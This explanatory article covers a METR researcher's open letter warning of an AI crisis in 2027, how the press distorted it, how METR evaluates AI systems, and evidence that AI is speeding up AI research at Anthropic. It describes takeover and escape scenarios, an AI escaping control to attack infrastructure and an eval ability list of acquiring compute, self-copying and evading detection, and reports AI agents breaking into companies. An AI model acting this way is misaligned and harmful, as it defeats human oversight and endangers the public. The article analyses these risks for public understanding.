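# Nikola Jurkovic's Thanksgiving 2026 letter warning of an AI crisis in 2027

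## What the letter says and who wrote it

On 26 November 2026, Thanksgiving Day in the United States, Nikola Jurkovic posted an open letter on X titled "A Warning About AI to My Loved Ones". Jurkovic works at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems for serious risks. He told his family and friends that 2027 could bring an event "much more disruptive than COVID". He also estimated about a one in two chance that humanity will die out or lose the power to run its own affairs by the end of 2030, unless development of the most capable AI systems slows substantially. He advised his readers to keep two weeks of food and water and some cash at home, and to press their politicians for international rules.

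AI safety researchers study how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of the field concerns frontier AI, which means the most capable systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do most of that work. Many of their systems now run as AI agents, which take a goal from a user and carry out the task by themselves over many steps, writing programs, searching the web and operating other software. Researchers disagree widely about how likely such systems are to cause a catastrophe. Faisal (2026), in *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*, reports that Jurkovic has previously acknowledged seeing higher risks than many of his peers.

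The summary below is based on press reports rather than the full post. Faisal, writing for the technology site Paktechstan, quotes the sentence about 2030 and the phrase about COVID word for word. RT en Español's *La aterradora carta de un especialista de IA a su familia* (2026), from the Spanish-language service of the Russian state broadcaster, includes translations of the opening line and of the 2030 sentence, which closely matches the English. For the rest, the reports give only paraphrase, so it is hard to tell how firmly Jurkovic put a given point, for instance whether he wrote that something could happen or that it probably would.

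### The contents of the letter

Jurkovic opens with the holiday. In RT en Español's translation, he calls this the first Thanksgiving on which he is not sure that "we" will make it to the next one. Faisal renders the line as doubt about whether his family will live to see it. In Hindi, Jagran's *एआई हो रहा बेकाबू* (2026) also has him unsure that "we" will be alive. The line is about death in these last two versions, but Jurkovic's figure for the end of 2027 also covers severe disruption of ordinary life, so the opening sounds somewhat darker than his estimate.

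Jurkovic had worried for years without speaking up and now felt that he had to, according to the Gujarati-language outlet Akila News (*AI સુરક્ષા સંશોધકની સનસનાટીભરી ચેતવણી*). Presumably he had kept quiet with his family and the general public, because he has been outspoken among colleagues. He has posted pieces such as "Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines" and "We urgently need to practice before we can pause" on online forums where AI safety researchers talk to each other. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can.) He wrote the letter for people who do not follow the field and would want to know what to do.

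As evidence that people are already losing control of AI, Jurkovic writes that AI systems broke into the computers of several companies in 2026, causing mostly financial damage. He warns that 2027 could be worse and could include mass casualties. Faisal writes that someone reportedly used AI systems to hack the companies, while Jagran attributes the break-ins to AI itself. (Punjabi Jagran's *ਏਆਈ ਹੋ ਰਿਹਾ ਬੇਕਾਬੂ!* (2026), from the same publisher, has nearly the same text as the Hindi report, so it isn't independent confirmation.) The difference matters because police and security companies are used to dealing with criminals who have powerful tools, but an agent that attacks a company without orders is a new problem. Jurkovic's forum writing suggests he has agents in mind. In a list of forecasts for the months to July 2027, he considers a repeat of an incident at Hugging Face, a company that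 hosts AI models, and describes the victim as a company that loses days of work defending itself against one agent or a swarm of them.

Three scenarios worry him most.

- An AI system escapes human control and breaks into critical infrastructure, meaning the systems that daily life depends on, such as electricity, water and payments. Akila News names banking and power grids as the possible targets. At the extreme, this scenario ends in a takeover, in which AI systems gain control over human affairs against people's will.
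- People with bad intentions use AI to help them build biological weapons. Here the AI system does what its user asks, and the danger comes from the user. Better control of AI by whoever happens to be operating it would do nothing to help.
- Political and business leaders hand too much decision-making power to machines. Jagran adds that they might do so carelessly, and that the machines could then pursue goals that run against human existence. Nobody has to break into anything for this to happen, and each step could be legal and voluntary.

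The last of these scenarios illustrates what Jurkovic means by "disempowerment" in his sentence about 2030. Humanity is disempowered if it loses the ability to decide its own future, whether or not people die. A takeover by force would cause this, and so would gradually handing decisions over to software.

Jurkovic expects that AI systems could surpass the smartest humans as early as 2027, which is the near end of a range and not necessarily the year he considers most likely. He argues that without strict global rules, systems that improve themselves could keep accelerating until people can no longer control them. In this process, usually called recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, describes it as AI building the next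 generation of AI without "the cumbersome detour" through the brains of human researchers. Much of Jurkovic's timetable depends on this process. If a company can run thousands of copies of an AI system that is merely as good as an excellent engineer, and have them work on its successor, the next system may arrive much sooner than the last one did.

The letter contains two probabilities. The one that made the headlines concerns 2030. "Absent a substantial deliberate slowdown of frontier AI development", Jurkovic writes, he thinks that the probability of humanity's destruction or disempowerment before the end of that year is "similar to that of a coin toss". This is a conditional probability, the chance of an event given that something else holds. In symbols:

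P(destruction or disempowerment by the end of 2030 | no slowdown) ≈ 0.5

Jurkovic uses "slowdown" to mean a deliberate and enforced reduction in the pace of frontier AI development, so a loss of pace caused by shortages of chips or electricity would not count. His figure applies only if there is no slowdown. To estimate the overall risk, he would also have to include how likely he thinks a slowdown is and how much danger would remain after one. The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) omits this condition. RT en Español keeps it but translates "disempowered" as "ceda el control" (hands over control), which fits the scenario of careless leaders better than a takeover by force. The English word covers both.

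The other figure is for the end of 2027 and is available only in paraphrase. By Faisal's account, Jurkovic sees a 5 to 20 per cent chance that the year will close without holiday celebrations, either because an AI system has taken over or because something has badly disrupted everyday life. This covers very different events, including a power failure that lasts through December but might kill few people. The figure also implies that Jurkovic sees an 80 to 95 per cent chance that the holidays will go ahead. His remark about COVID also concerns an event that he thinks could happen in 2027, but the report does not give a separate probability for it.

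Even if none of this happens, Jurkovic expects an enormous economic upheaval. He predicts that most of today's jobs could disappear within a decade, leaving a majority of the world's people unemployed. Plans for education, careers and starting a family could fall apart sooner, within one to five years. The prediction of mass unemployment is a much stronger claim than the prediction that today's jobs could disappear. Old occupations have vanished before while new ones took their place, so mass unemployment would follow only if AI could also do most of the new jobs, or if the change came too fast for people to move into them.

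According to Faisal's summary, Jurkovic advises families to store about two weeks' worth of food and water and keep some cash at home in case online banking fails. These supplies would help in the milder half of his 2027 estimate, when shops, running water or card payments fail and then recover. They would be of little use against a takeover, and Jurkovic does not suggest otherwise in any of the reports.

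Jurkovic's larger request is for strict international rules that would slow the race to build more powerful systems and give the world time to evaluate the risks. The usual argument for making such rules international is that a company or country that slows down alone expects its rivals to overtake it. He asks readers to raise the matter with their political representatives. He also wants more people to work on AI safety, including people from outside computer science, such as engineers, economists and philosophers. RT en Español reports this as an appeal to specialists to devote their careers to the subject. Faisal reports instead that Jurkovic asks his readers to encourage such people, which is a more natural request in a letter to relatives.

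### Nikola Jurkovic

METR's staff page lists Nikola Jurkovic as a member of technical staff whose work covers running evaluations, threat modelling and AI forecasting. He has a degree in Artificial Intelligence and Society from Harvard, which matches press descriptions of him as Harvard-educated.

In the letter, Jurkovic reasons from the abilities of AI systems to their dangers and then to dates, which is close to what he does for a living. Executing evaluations means running the tests that show what an AI system can do. Threat modelling means working out step by step how a system could cause serious harm and which abilities it would need at each step. Forecasting means trying to predict when AI systems will have those abilities.

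Jagran also reports that he worked on safety testing for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. METR's description of his job makes that plausible, but its staff page doesn't mention any specific model, so the claim should be treated as a press report. Little in the letter depends on it, because Jurkovic's argument is about systems that do not exist yet.

Some of Jurkovic's forum posts are about running student groups on AI safety. For reading groups, he advises organisers to have members read the text during the meeting, because most will not have read it beforehand. His later posts focus on the next two years. He suggests that people who want to influence how AI turns out consider spending 2027 and 2028 in the San Francisco Bay Area or Washington, and treat the move as a long work trip. He adds that someone who thinks death within the year is very likely might prefer to be with loved ones.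 He also urges his colleagues to contact friends outside the field one by one and persuade them to switch to AI safety, the same appeal he makes to his family's acquaintances in the letter.

Jurkovic gives his colleagues, who can argue back, much the same picture as he gives his relatives, which is decent evidence that he means what he wrote. It doesn't show that the picture is right, because people in a small field read each other's forecasts and may have joined it because they were already worried, so they can sincerely share the same mistaken view.

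### METR and how it tests AI systems

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) describes itself in a job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, as a nonprofit that develops scientific methods to assess what AI systems can do, the risks they pose and the measures against those risks. It concentrates on two threats, the automation of AI research and development, which recursive self-improvement depends on, and misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend.

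METR says that it carried out the first independent safety evaluations, in informal cooperation with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2022, and the first evaluations of whether people could lose control of an AI system. It also says that it was the first outside organization to use a company's internal information about training in an evaluation. METR was addressing job applicants when it made these claims, but they still show that it works from outside the companies and depends on them for access.

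An evaluation, or "eval", is a structured test of an AI system. METR says in another advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff*, that its capabilities research aims to measure frontier models accurately on "threat-relevant tasks", such as acting autonomously or automating AI research, and to predict future capabilities. In outline, such a test runs as follows.

1. Researchers pick a threat and list the abilities it would require. A system that was to survive outside its developer's control, for example, would need to obtain computing power, copy itself there and avoid detection.
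2. They write tasks that call on those abilities and that a program or a person can score. The tasks may be harmless in themselves, such as finding a fault in a piece of software or training a small AI model to a set standard.
3. They ask skilled people to do the same tasks and record how long each one takes.
4. They connect the AI model to software that lets it type commands, read the results and try again, inside a computer environment separate from the outside world. Then they set it the tasks, usually several times each, because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.
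5. They compare its successes and failures with the human times.

The result that METR is best known for is the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. Researchers estimate it by fitting a curve to the scores:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the system's time horizon, and β describes how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. Suppose a system has a time horizon of two hours and β is 1. A task that takes a person eight hours is two doublings longer, so the system's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e²), or about 12 per cent. Because the horizon is measured in human working time, researchers can compare systems from different years on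 a single scale and track how fast the horizon is growing.

METR also studies the AI companies themselves. On 5 November 2026, three weeks before the letter, it published a report on how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a summary by a newsletter writer who follows the field closely, gives METR's central estimate as a doubling of the earlier rate of progress, with wide uncertainty. METR thinks most of the increase probably comes from the AI systems' own contribution. Jurkovic's warning to his family that AI may soon improve itself therefore concerns a question his employer had just investigated.

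None of this work produces an estimate like a coin-toss chance of a catastrophe by 2030. An evaluation can show that a system can do a certain kind of task under test conditions. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe also requires judging what future systems will be inclined to do, how well companies will guard them, how governments will react and how quickly defenders will repair weaknesses. METR's measurements can inform some of those judgements but cannot replace them.

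Jurkovic wrote the letter in his own name, and the judgements in it are his. Faisal notes that Jurkovic took care to present his numbers as personal assessments rather than established probabilities. A later report, Akila News' *AI વિકાસની ગતિ પર સંશોધકની ચેતવણી* (2026), likewise describes the fears and figures as his own estimates, not scientific findings. The letter is therefore not a METR finding, though his affiliation with METR indicates what he works on and what he is in a position to know.

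He also knows more about some of the letter's claims than others. Loss of control and self-improving AI are METR's main subjects, and he has seen evidence on them that few people outside the AI companies have seen. Biologists are better placed to judge how hard it is to make a biological weapon, and the engineers who run a bank's systems or an electricity grid are better placed to judge how it would recover from an attack. His forecast of worldwide unemployment depends on economics at least as much as on what AI systems can do.

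## How the press reported the letter and how people responded

Jurkovic posted the letter shortly before 17:00 GMT on 26 November, according to the time encoded in the post's address. Within about two days, news outlets had reported it in English, Spanish, Hindi, Punjabi, Gujarati and Arabic. Most people who know of the letter probably know it from such reports, which are a few hundred words long and often translated. The reports give broadly the same account of Jurkovic's fears and his advice to store food and keep cash, but they differ on how likely the worst outcome is, when it might happen, what could prevent it and how many experts are giving the warning.

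### How the story spread

Akila News published its Gujarati report at 12:31 GMT on 27 November, less than 20 hours after the post. RT en Español followed three hours later. In Colombia, Radio Santa Fe reproduced the RT text the same day, crediting RT, as *Aterradora carta de especialista de IA a su familia* (2026).

On 28 November Deccan Chronicle, an English-language Indian newspaper, ran a story by the Indian news agency ANI. Jagran published a Hindi version that afternoon, and its sister site Punjabi Jagran published a Punjabi one nine minutes later. The Yemeni outlet Khabar Agency (2026) credited only "agencies" as its source in *باحث في سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذر من أزمة عالمية محتملة بحلول عام 2027*. Faisal wrote his article the same day. Breitbart, a right-wing American news site, also covered the letter.

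Fewer of these articles are independent accounts than their number suggests. Radio Santa Fe's report adds nothing to RT's, and the two Jagran reports count as one account. Faisal's sentence about Jurkovic's numbers being personal assessments closely resembles one in Breitbart's report, so one writer may have drawn on the other, or both on a third. A detail that several outlets share may therefore come from a single reader of the letter.

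Other details each appear in only one report. Khabar Agency says Jurkovic praised the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, as a model. Akila News reports that he predicted money and traditional forms of power could lose their meaning by 2030. Neither RT nor Faisal mentions these points. They may well be in the letter, but a writer could also have added them, so they are worth checking against the post before repeating.

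### Checking a headline against the letter

Readers can check the coverage against the original in a few minutes, because RT's article links to the post on X and Faisal quotes the most important sentence in English. That sentence has five parts, and a report can leave out any of them.

- The condition: "Absent a substantial deliberate slowdown of frontier AI development".
- The status of the claim: "I think".
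- The event: humanity "is destroyed or disempowered".
- The deadline: "before the end of 2030".
- The odds: "similar to that of a coin toss".

The table gives the same kind of check for five headlines. The left-hand column uses wording from the press quotations and summaries described earlier. The translations of the Hindi, Gujarati and Spanish headlines are close to literal.

| In the letter | In the headline | What changed |
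|---|---|---|
| A coin toss that humanity "is destroyed or disempowered" by the end of 2030, absent a slowdown | "AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns" (Deccan Chronicle) | The condition is gone, and so is any description of the event |
| The same sentence | "a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030 Without a Slowdown" (Faisal) | The condition is there, but disempowerment has become death |
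| 2027 could bring an event "much more disruptive than COVID" | A disaster even bigger than Covid will come in 2027 (Akila News) | "Could" has become "will", and disruption has become disaster |
| One man's letter to his family and friends | Experts warn of a crisis bigger than corona in 2027 (Jagran) | One author has become several |
| The first Thanksgiving on which he is not sure that "we" will reach the next | The terrifying letter of an AI specialist to his family: "I don't know if we'll make it to the next Thanksgiving" (RT en Español) | The editors have added "terrifying" and loosened the quotation |

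Faisal's headline stated the condition in only three words, so lack of space doesn't explain why others left it out. Nobody could fit all five parts of the coin-toss sentence into ten words, however. Faisal's coin toss "on survival" also implies a higher risk of death than Jurkovic gave, because Jurkovic's figure includes disempowerment, which people could survive.

RT's headline quoted the line loosely, a minor change but a reminder that quotations in headlines may not be exact. The body of the article gives the line as "no estoy seguro de que lleguemos" (I am not sure that we will make it). Radio Santa Fe's editors used that wording in the headline of their reprint, making it more faithful to the article than RT's headline.

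### "Much more disruptive than COVID"

Jurkovic forecast a crisis more disruptive than COVID, which is different from forecasting a deadlier one. Besides killing people, COVID closed schools, borders and workplaces and kept families apart for months. A long failure of electricity or card payments across several countries could disrupt life more than that while killing far fewer people.

RT keeps the word, translating it as "perturbador", and quotes the whole phrase. Khabar Agency writes of a possible crisis that may exceed the pandemic "in its impact", which is vaguer but fair. The Jagran sites use "bigger", and the body of Akila's article describes an upheaval "more destructive" than COVID-19. None of these outlets wrote "deadlier", but a reader could easily get that impression, because "bigger than corona" suggests a death toll and the reports go on to mention mass deaths in 2027. Jurkovic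 does fear mass casualties that year, but in the press accounts that is a separate warning, and he does not compare the number with COVID's.

Akila's headline changes the claim most, since it turns a possibility into a prediction. The article below it says the upheaval "may" come, and only if governments fail to bring in strict global rules at once. Many readers will have seen only the headline.

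RT's headline has no date for the crisis, but the article's opening sentence creates a different problem. It describes a world crisis in 2027 with consequences ranging from infrastructure failures to mass job losses and even human extinction. In the letter these have separate timetables, and RT gives the 2030 date and the ten-year period correctly further down. Anyone who stopped after the first paragraph would think that Jurkovic expected all of it to be at stake within a year. (The editors also filed the story under the tags "Holidays" and "End of the world".)

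### The coin toss and its missing condition

The 2030 estimate comes with a condition, and it is an argument for action because Jurkovic thinks a deliberate slowdown would change the odds. Without the condition, the number reads as a prophecy and the letter's political request makes little sense.

RT and Radio Santa Fe quote the sentence in full, including the condition that there is no slowdown. Faisal includes the condition in his headline, opening paragraph and quotation. Deccan Chronicle omits it from the line below its headline, but uses softer wording there, saying that AI "could pose serious threats" to survival, infrastructure and livelihoods. Khabar Agency omits it from the body of its article, which puts the chance of existential crises or loss of control at about 50 per cent, though the next paragraph reports Jurkovic's call for international rules.

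Khabar Agency also moved the deadline a year earlier, writing "before 2030" where Jurkovic wrote "before the end of 2030". This shortens the forecast period from about 49 months to about 37, which makes the same probability noticeably more alarming. The phrase "by 2030" in other headlines is ambiguous, since some readers will take it to mean the start of the year.

Coverage of the estimate for the end of 2027 was worse. Of the reports other than Breitbart's, only Faisal's explains it properly, though his summary line calls it a chance of "major disruption" and only the body of his article mentions the possible AI takeover. RT, Khabar Agency and the Jagran sites do not mention the estimate. Akila News gives the numbers but misinterprets them, saying that 5 to 20 per cent of people may be left without a vacation by the end of 2027.

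Two mistakes probably produced that sentence. The writer took "the holidays", which in American English are the weeks from Thanksgiving to New Year, to mean time off work, as "holiday" does in much of the world. The writer also turned a probability into a share of the population. Jurkovic's percentages are the chance that the event happens at all, but in Akila's version the event is certain and most people escape it. That version would describe nothing unusual, because far more than 20 per cent of the world's people go without a vacation in an ordinary year.

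Akila also reports that Jurkovic is unsure whether he will live to see "the next disaster", but in the letter he is unsure about the next Thanksgiving. Jagran's Hindi text contains similar errors. Read literally, one sentence says that corona will become a bigger threat than AI in 2027, and another describes people with bad intentions using biological weapons to make biological weapons. Punjabi Jagran gets both sentences right. These errors are easy to spot and do little harm. A fluent sentence that omits a condition is more likely to mislead readers because it doesn't look wrong.

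### From one researcher to "experts"

Jagran refers to experts, in the plural, in its headline, summary, list of highlights and picture caption. The summary credits them with advising people to store 14 days of rations and water. In the body of the article, that advice, the comparison with the pandemic and the date all come from Jurkovic alone.

The article quotes two other scientists. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern AI, warns that people are rapidly building AI that they do not know how to control. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who did much of the early work on the methods behind modern AI, expects that AI could become more intelligent than humans within a few years and thinks someone must find a way to control it. Neither man was responding to the letter, and neither mentions 2027, COVID or storing food in the passages Jagran quotes.

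Jagran is right that distinguished people share Jurkovic's worry about AI. Khabar Agency makes the point more accurately, calling him one of a long list of scientists and technologists who have warned about very powerful systems. But they do not necessarily agree with his probability estimate. Faisal cites Hinton's estimate of a 10 per cent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. This is a much lower probability than Jurkovic's, for a narrower event over a longer period. It supports taking the danger seriously, but not Jurkovic's estimate of about 50 per cent by 2030.

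"Experts warn" also suggests that specialists met, considered the evidence and reached a view. Faisal mentions two events closer to that description. In September, a United Nations scientific panel issued a brief on AI getting out of human control, and in October, around 400 scientists called for an international oversight body. Both events came before the letter, so neither could have endorsed its estimates.

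Jurkovic's two caveats would have corrected much of this, but few outlets reported them. Faisal includes both, saying that the numbers are personal assessments and that Jurkovic has acknowledged seeing higher risks than many of his peers. Khabar Agency includes only the first. Akila News also includes the first, explaining that the figure is not exact or scientific, but attaches the explanation to its mistaken sentence about vacations. RT, Radio Santa Fe and the two Jagran sites include neither. The second caveat is more useful, because readers who know that Jurkovic is more worried than many in his field will not mistake his estimate for the field's.

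RT also leaves out that Jurkovic works at METR. It identifies him as an AI safety researcher, but without knowing his employer, readers can't easily judge what he might know.

### How many people saw it

The letter had 809,000 views on X by Friday 27 November, according to both Jagran sites. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so the figure includes people who scrolled past and counts some people more than once.

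An earlier warning drew far more views than the letter. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reported that one of his posts received 24.1 million views, 13,800 reposts and 119,000 likes within two days. The view count was about 30 times the letter's first-day figure, a gap too large for the extra day to explain.

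Zeteo reported that Coxon's thread soon dominated headlines and cable news and prompted people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to voice their own fears publicly. The letter seems not to have had these effects. Coxon had just given up a job at one of the companies he was writing about and was describing what its staff say in private, while Jurkovic still has his job at an outside evaluator and was describing his own expectations. By late November the public had also heard many similar warnings, so another one was less surprising.

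### Responses to the letter

Neither METR nor any named colleague of Jurkovic's or named sceptic appears to have published a response to the letter, and the reports do not quote any replies posted on X. Khabar Agency calls the warning "controversial" but does not name anyone who disputes it, and Akila News says it is causing a stir around the world without naming anyone who has reacted.

On the same Thanksgiving, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, gave thanks that "we are not dead yet, nor do we yet seem doomed" and for the growing number of people working to prevent a catastrophe. The newsletter went out nearly two hours before Jurkovic posted, so it cannot be a reply. It also does not contradict him, since "doomed" normally means that the outcome is settled, and someone who puts the risk at one half and thinks a slowdown would reduce it could write the same sentence.

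METR's silence is understandable, because an organization that wants people to trust its measurements has reasons to stay out of a dispute over an employee's personal forecast. Endorsing the number would make it look like a METR finding, and rejecting it would look like a reprimand. Other researchers may have stayed silent because they found little new in the letter and because it appeared at the start of a holiday weekend. This silence doesn't show whether METR or the other researchers agree with Jurkovic. His own acknowledgement that many peers see lower risks is better evidence of disagreement than any published reply.

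### The dispute over METR's independence

Breitbart accused Jurkovic's employer, METR, of being close to Anthropic and to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists consider AI catastrophe one of the world's most urgent problems, and the movement's donors have paid for much of the research on it. If the charge is right, readers might suspect METR's staff of serving Anthropic's interests or of having assumed from the start that AI is extremely dangerous.

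METR says that it is funded by donations and that AI companies, which would include Anthropic, do not pay it to evaluate their models. It has accepted free access to models and computing credits.

A company can influence an evaluator without paying it. METR depends on AI companies for access, and Anthropic could refuse it next time. That gives METR a reason to keep Anthropic reasonably content, which weakens its independence. But the obvious effect would be to make METR too gentle with Anthropic, which would not explain why a METR employee publicly wants Anthropic's main business slowed down.

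A more suspicious version of the charge is that alarm benefits Anthropic. Warnings about enormous power can work as advertising, and strict rules can hurt small rivals more than large companies with many lawyers. The suspicion is common enough that Coxon felt the need to write "This is not a marketing stunt". RT's article on the letter linked to a profile of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that had the word "sect" in its headline. But Jurkovic asks for international rules that would slow the most advanced systems, and Anthropic is one of the few companies that build them. Such rules would hurt Anthropic more than a small firm working far behind the frontier, so the suspicion fits his proposal less well than it would fit a licensing scheme with expensive paperwork.

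The point about effective altruism is harder to answer by showing who funds whom, because people can share assumptions without paying each other. An organization set up to look for catastrophic risks will tend to attract staff who already expect them, and METR's funding policy doesn't change that. The best protection is work that outsiders can examine, such as published tasks, scores and methods, because sceptics can then repeat the measurements regardless of what the original researchers believe.

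The charge therefore matters more for some parts of the letter than for others. Investigators with no connection to METR can establish whether AI agents broke into companies in 2026. Jurkovic's coin-toss estimate is a judgement about events that have not happened, and none of the press accounts gives a calculation behind it. Readers can check less of this estimate, so it matters more who made it and whom he spends his time with.

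## Could AI begin to improve itself in 2027?

Jurkovic's date depends on recursive self-improvement. If AI systems don't start doing much of the research that produces their successors, capabilities may keep rising at roughly their recent pace, and the danger of an AI takeover would come later, if at all.

People use the term in two different ways. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help, and adds that "we are not there yet" and that the outcome is not inevitable. Others use it for any large contribution by AI to AI research, which is already happening. Some of the disagreement about 2027 is only about which definition people are using.

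### How the loop works

Companies improve their models by running many experiments. A researcher thinks of a better training method, writes the code for it, trains a small model and compares the result with the old method. If the idea works, the company uses it in its next large model. Anthropic has sometimes called such an improvement a "compute multiplier", because it has the same effect as training with more chips. AI can speed up this process.

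1. AI agents take over part of the work, at first mainly writing and running code.
2. Researchers can then test more ideas in a week, so they find improvements sooner.
3. The next model arrives earlier, or is better than it would have been.
4. That model can do parts of the work that its predecessor could not, such as working out why an experiment failed and proposing another.
5. Research speeds up again, and people do a smaller share of it. When their share reaches zero, the company has recursive self-improvement in Anthropic's strict sense.

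Examples of the second step are easy to find. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports an Anthropic researcher's account that colleagues used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to program, and now try far more of them. The later steps are less certain because several things could hold the loop back.

One is computing power. An untested idea is worth little, and tests need chips. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who gives only his own opinion and notes that some colleagues disagree, uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

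research speed = (labour speed)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

Labour speed here means how many times faster researchers work than they did without AI, and computing power is also a multiple of its old level. If AI makes researchers 3.5 times as fast while the number of chips stays the same, research goes twice as fast. If they become 10 times as fast, research goes about 3.5 times as fast. But by Kwa's figures the supply of chips triples each year, which by itself would make research about 1.6 times as fast.

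Slow experiments are a related problem. A large training run can occupy a data centre for weeks or months, and writing code faster doesn't shorten it. Researchers can run small experiments in the meantime, but a method that works on a small model sometimes fails on a large one.

Researchers also tend to find the easy improvements first. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies used to make up for these diminishing returns by hiring more people and buying more chips. When research speeds up, the easy ideas run out sooner, so AI has to contribute more each year just to keep progress at the new pace.

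The remaining obstacle is judgement about which experiments are worth running and what surprising results mean, which researchers often call "research taste". Suppose a researcher spends half the week programming and half thinking, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of thought. Even if AI did all the programming instantly, the researcher could get at most twice as much done. Kwa argues that the amount of thought isn't so fixed in real research. Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, which would have been impossible if every line still required as much thought as before. But some of the extra code may be wordy, or may serve experiments that nobody would have bothered with before.

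### What METR measured at Anthropic

The best public evidence on how far AI self-improvement has progressed comes from METR, Jurkovic's employer. A small team spent eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmark scores (models' results on a fixed set of tasks), training compute, headcount and AI usage, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released, but did not try those models itself.

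METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number for each model. The research group Epoch AI designed the index. METR found that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it accounts for error in each model's score but not for which models were included. When METR changed its assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

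The headline estimate is a judgement based on this index and other evidence. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. AP (2026) left out the restriction to these tasks, reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

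The result depends a good deal on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could argue that capabilities jumped once, when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, and otherwise followed their old trend. The internal models' scores make a lasting change of pace more plausible. But when METR included models from every developer, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR says this could be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the earlier models were better than their scores suggested, some of the apparent acceleration comes from underrating them.

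METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the present speed-up, perhaps 80 per cent. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one employee named hiring as probably the biggest. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, they put their personal speed-up from the best internal model at about 12 times on average, but METR treated that as very loose evidence. People are evidently poor judges of their own speed. In an earlier METR experiment, which Kwa recalls, software developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. Those developers had older tools and less practice with them, so the size of the error may not carry over.

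AI still does not run the process. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers spoke of "signs of life". In Anthropic's loop, AI therefore helps people a great deal, but it is still a forecast that the loop will close without them.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no obvious ones that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This matters more to Jurkovic's date than the doubling does, because the date requires the pace to keep rising. It is also among the hardest findings for outsiders to check, because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, took out details of the bottlenecks and most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that such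 details could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

Even publishing everything might not settle the matter. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that Anthropic's researchers were as uncertain as METR's own about how to combine it. METR also lists weaknesses in the visible evidence. Anthropic's models now score close to the maximum on many benchmarks, which makes further gains harder to measure. The company may have gone through an unusually slow spell before October 2025, which would make any later pace look fast by comparison. METR disclosed that a member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work.

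Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In August it reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa writes that a private version of that report gave a central estimate just under two but acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

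### Why a doubled pace is not yet a runaway

The figures in the table apply if the pace stays where METR found it. They show how long Anthropic would need to make progress that used to take a year, and how long its progress in the 13 months between Jurkovic's letter and the end of 2027 would have taken at the old pace.

| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Time for a year of old-pace progress | Old-pace progress by the end of 2027 |
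|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | about 9 months | about 17 months |
| 2 times | 6 months | about 26 months |
| 3 times | 4 months | about 39 months |

Even the pace in the lowest row is fast, given how much AI improved in 2025 and 2026, but in every row the pace is constant. Progress that has sped up will not necessarily keep accelerating. For example, a company that gives its researchers a much better programming tool may get a large speed-up once and then stay at the new level.

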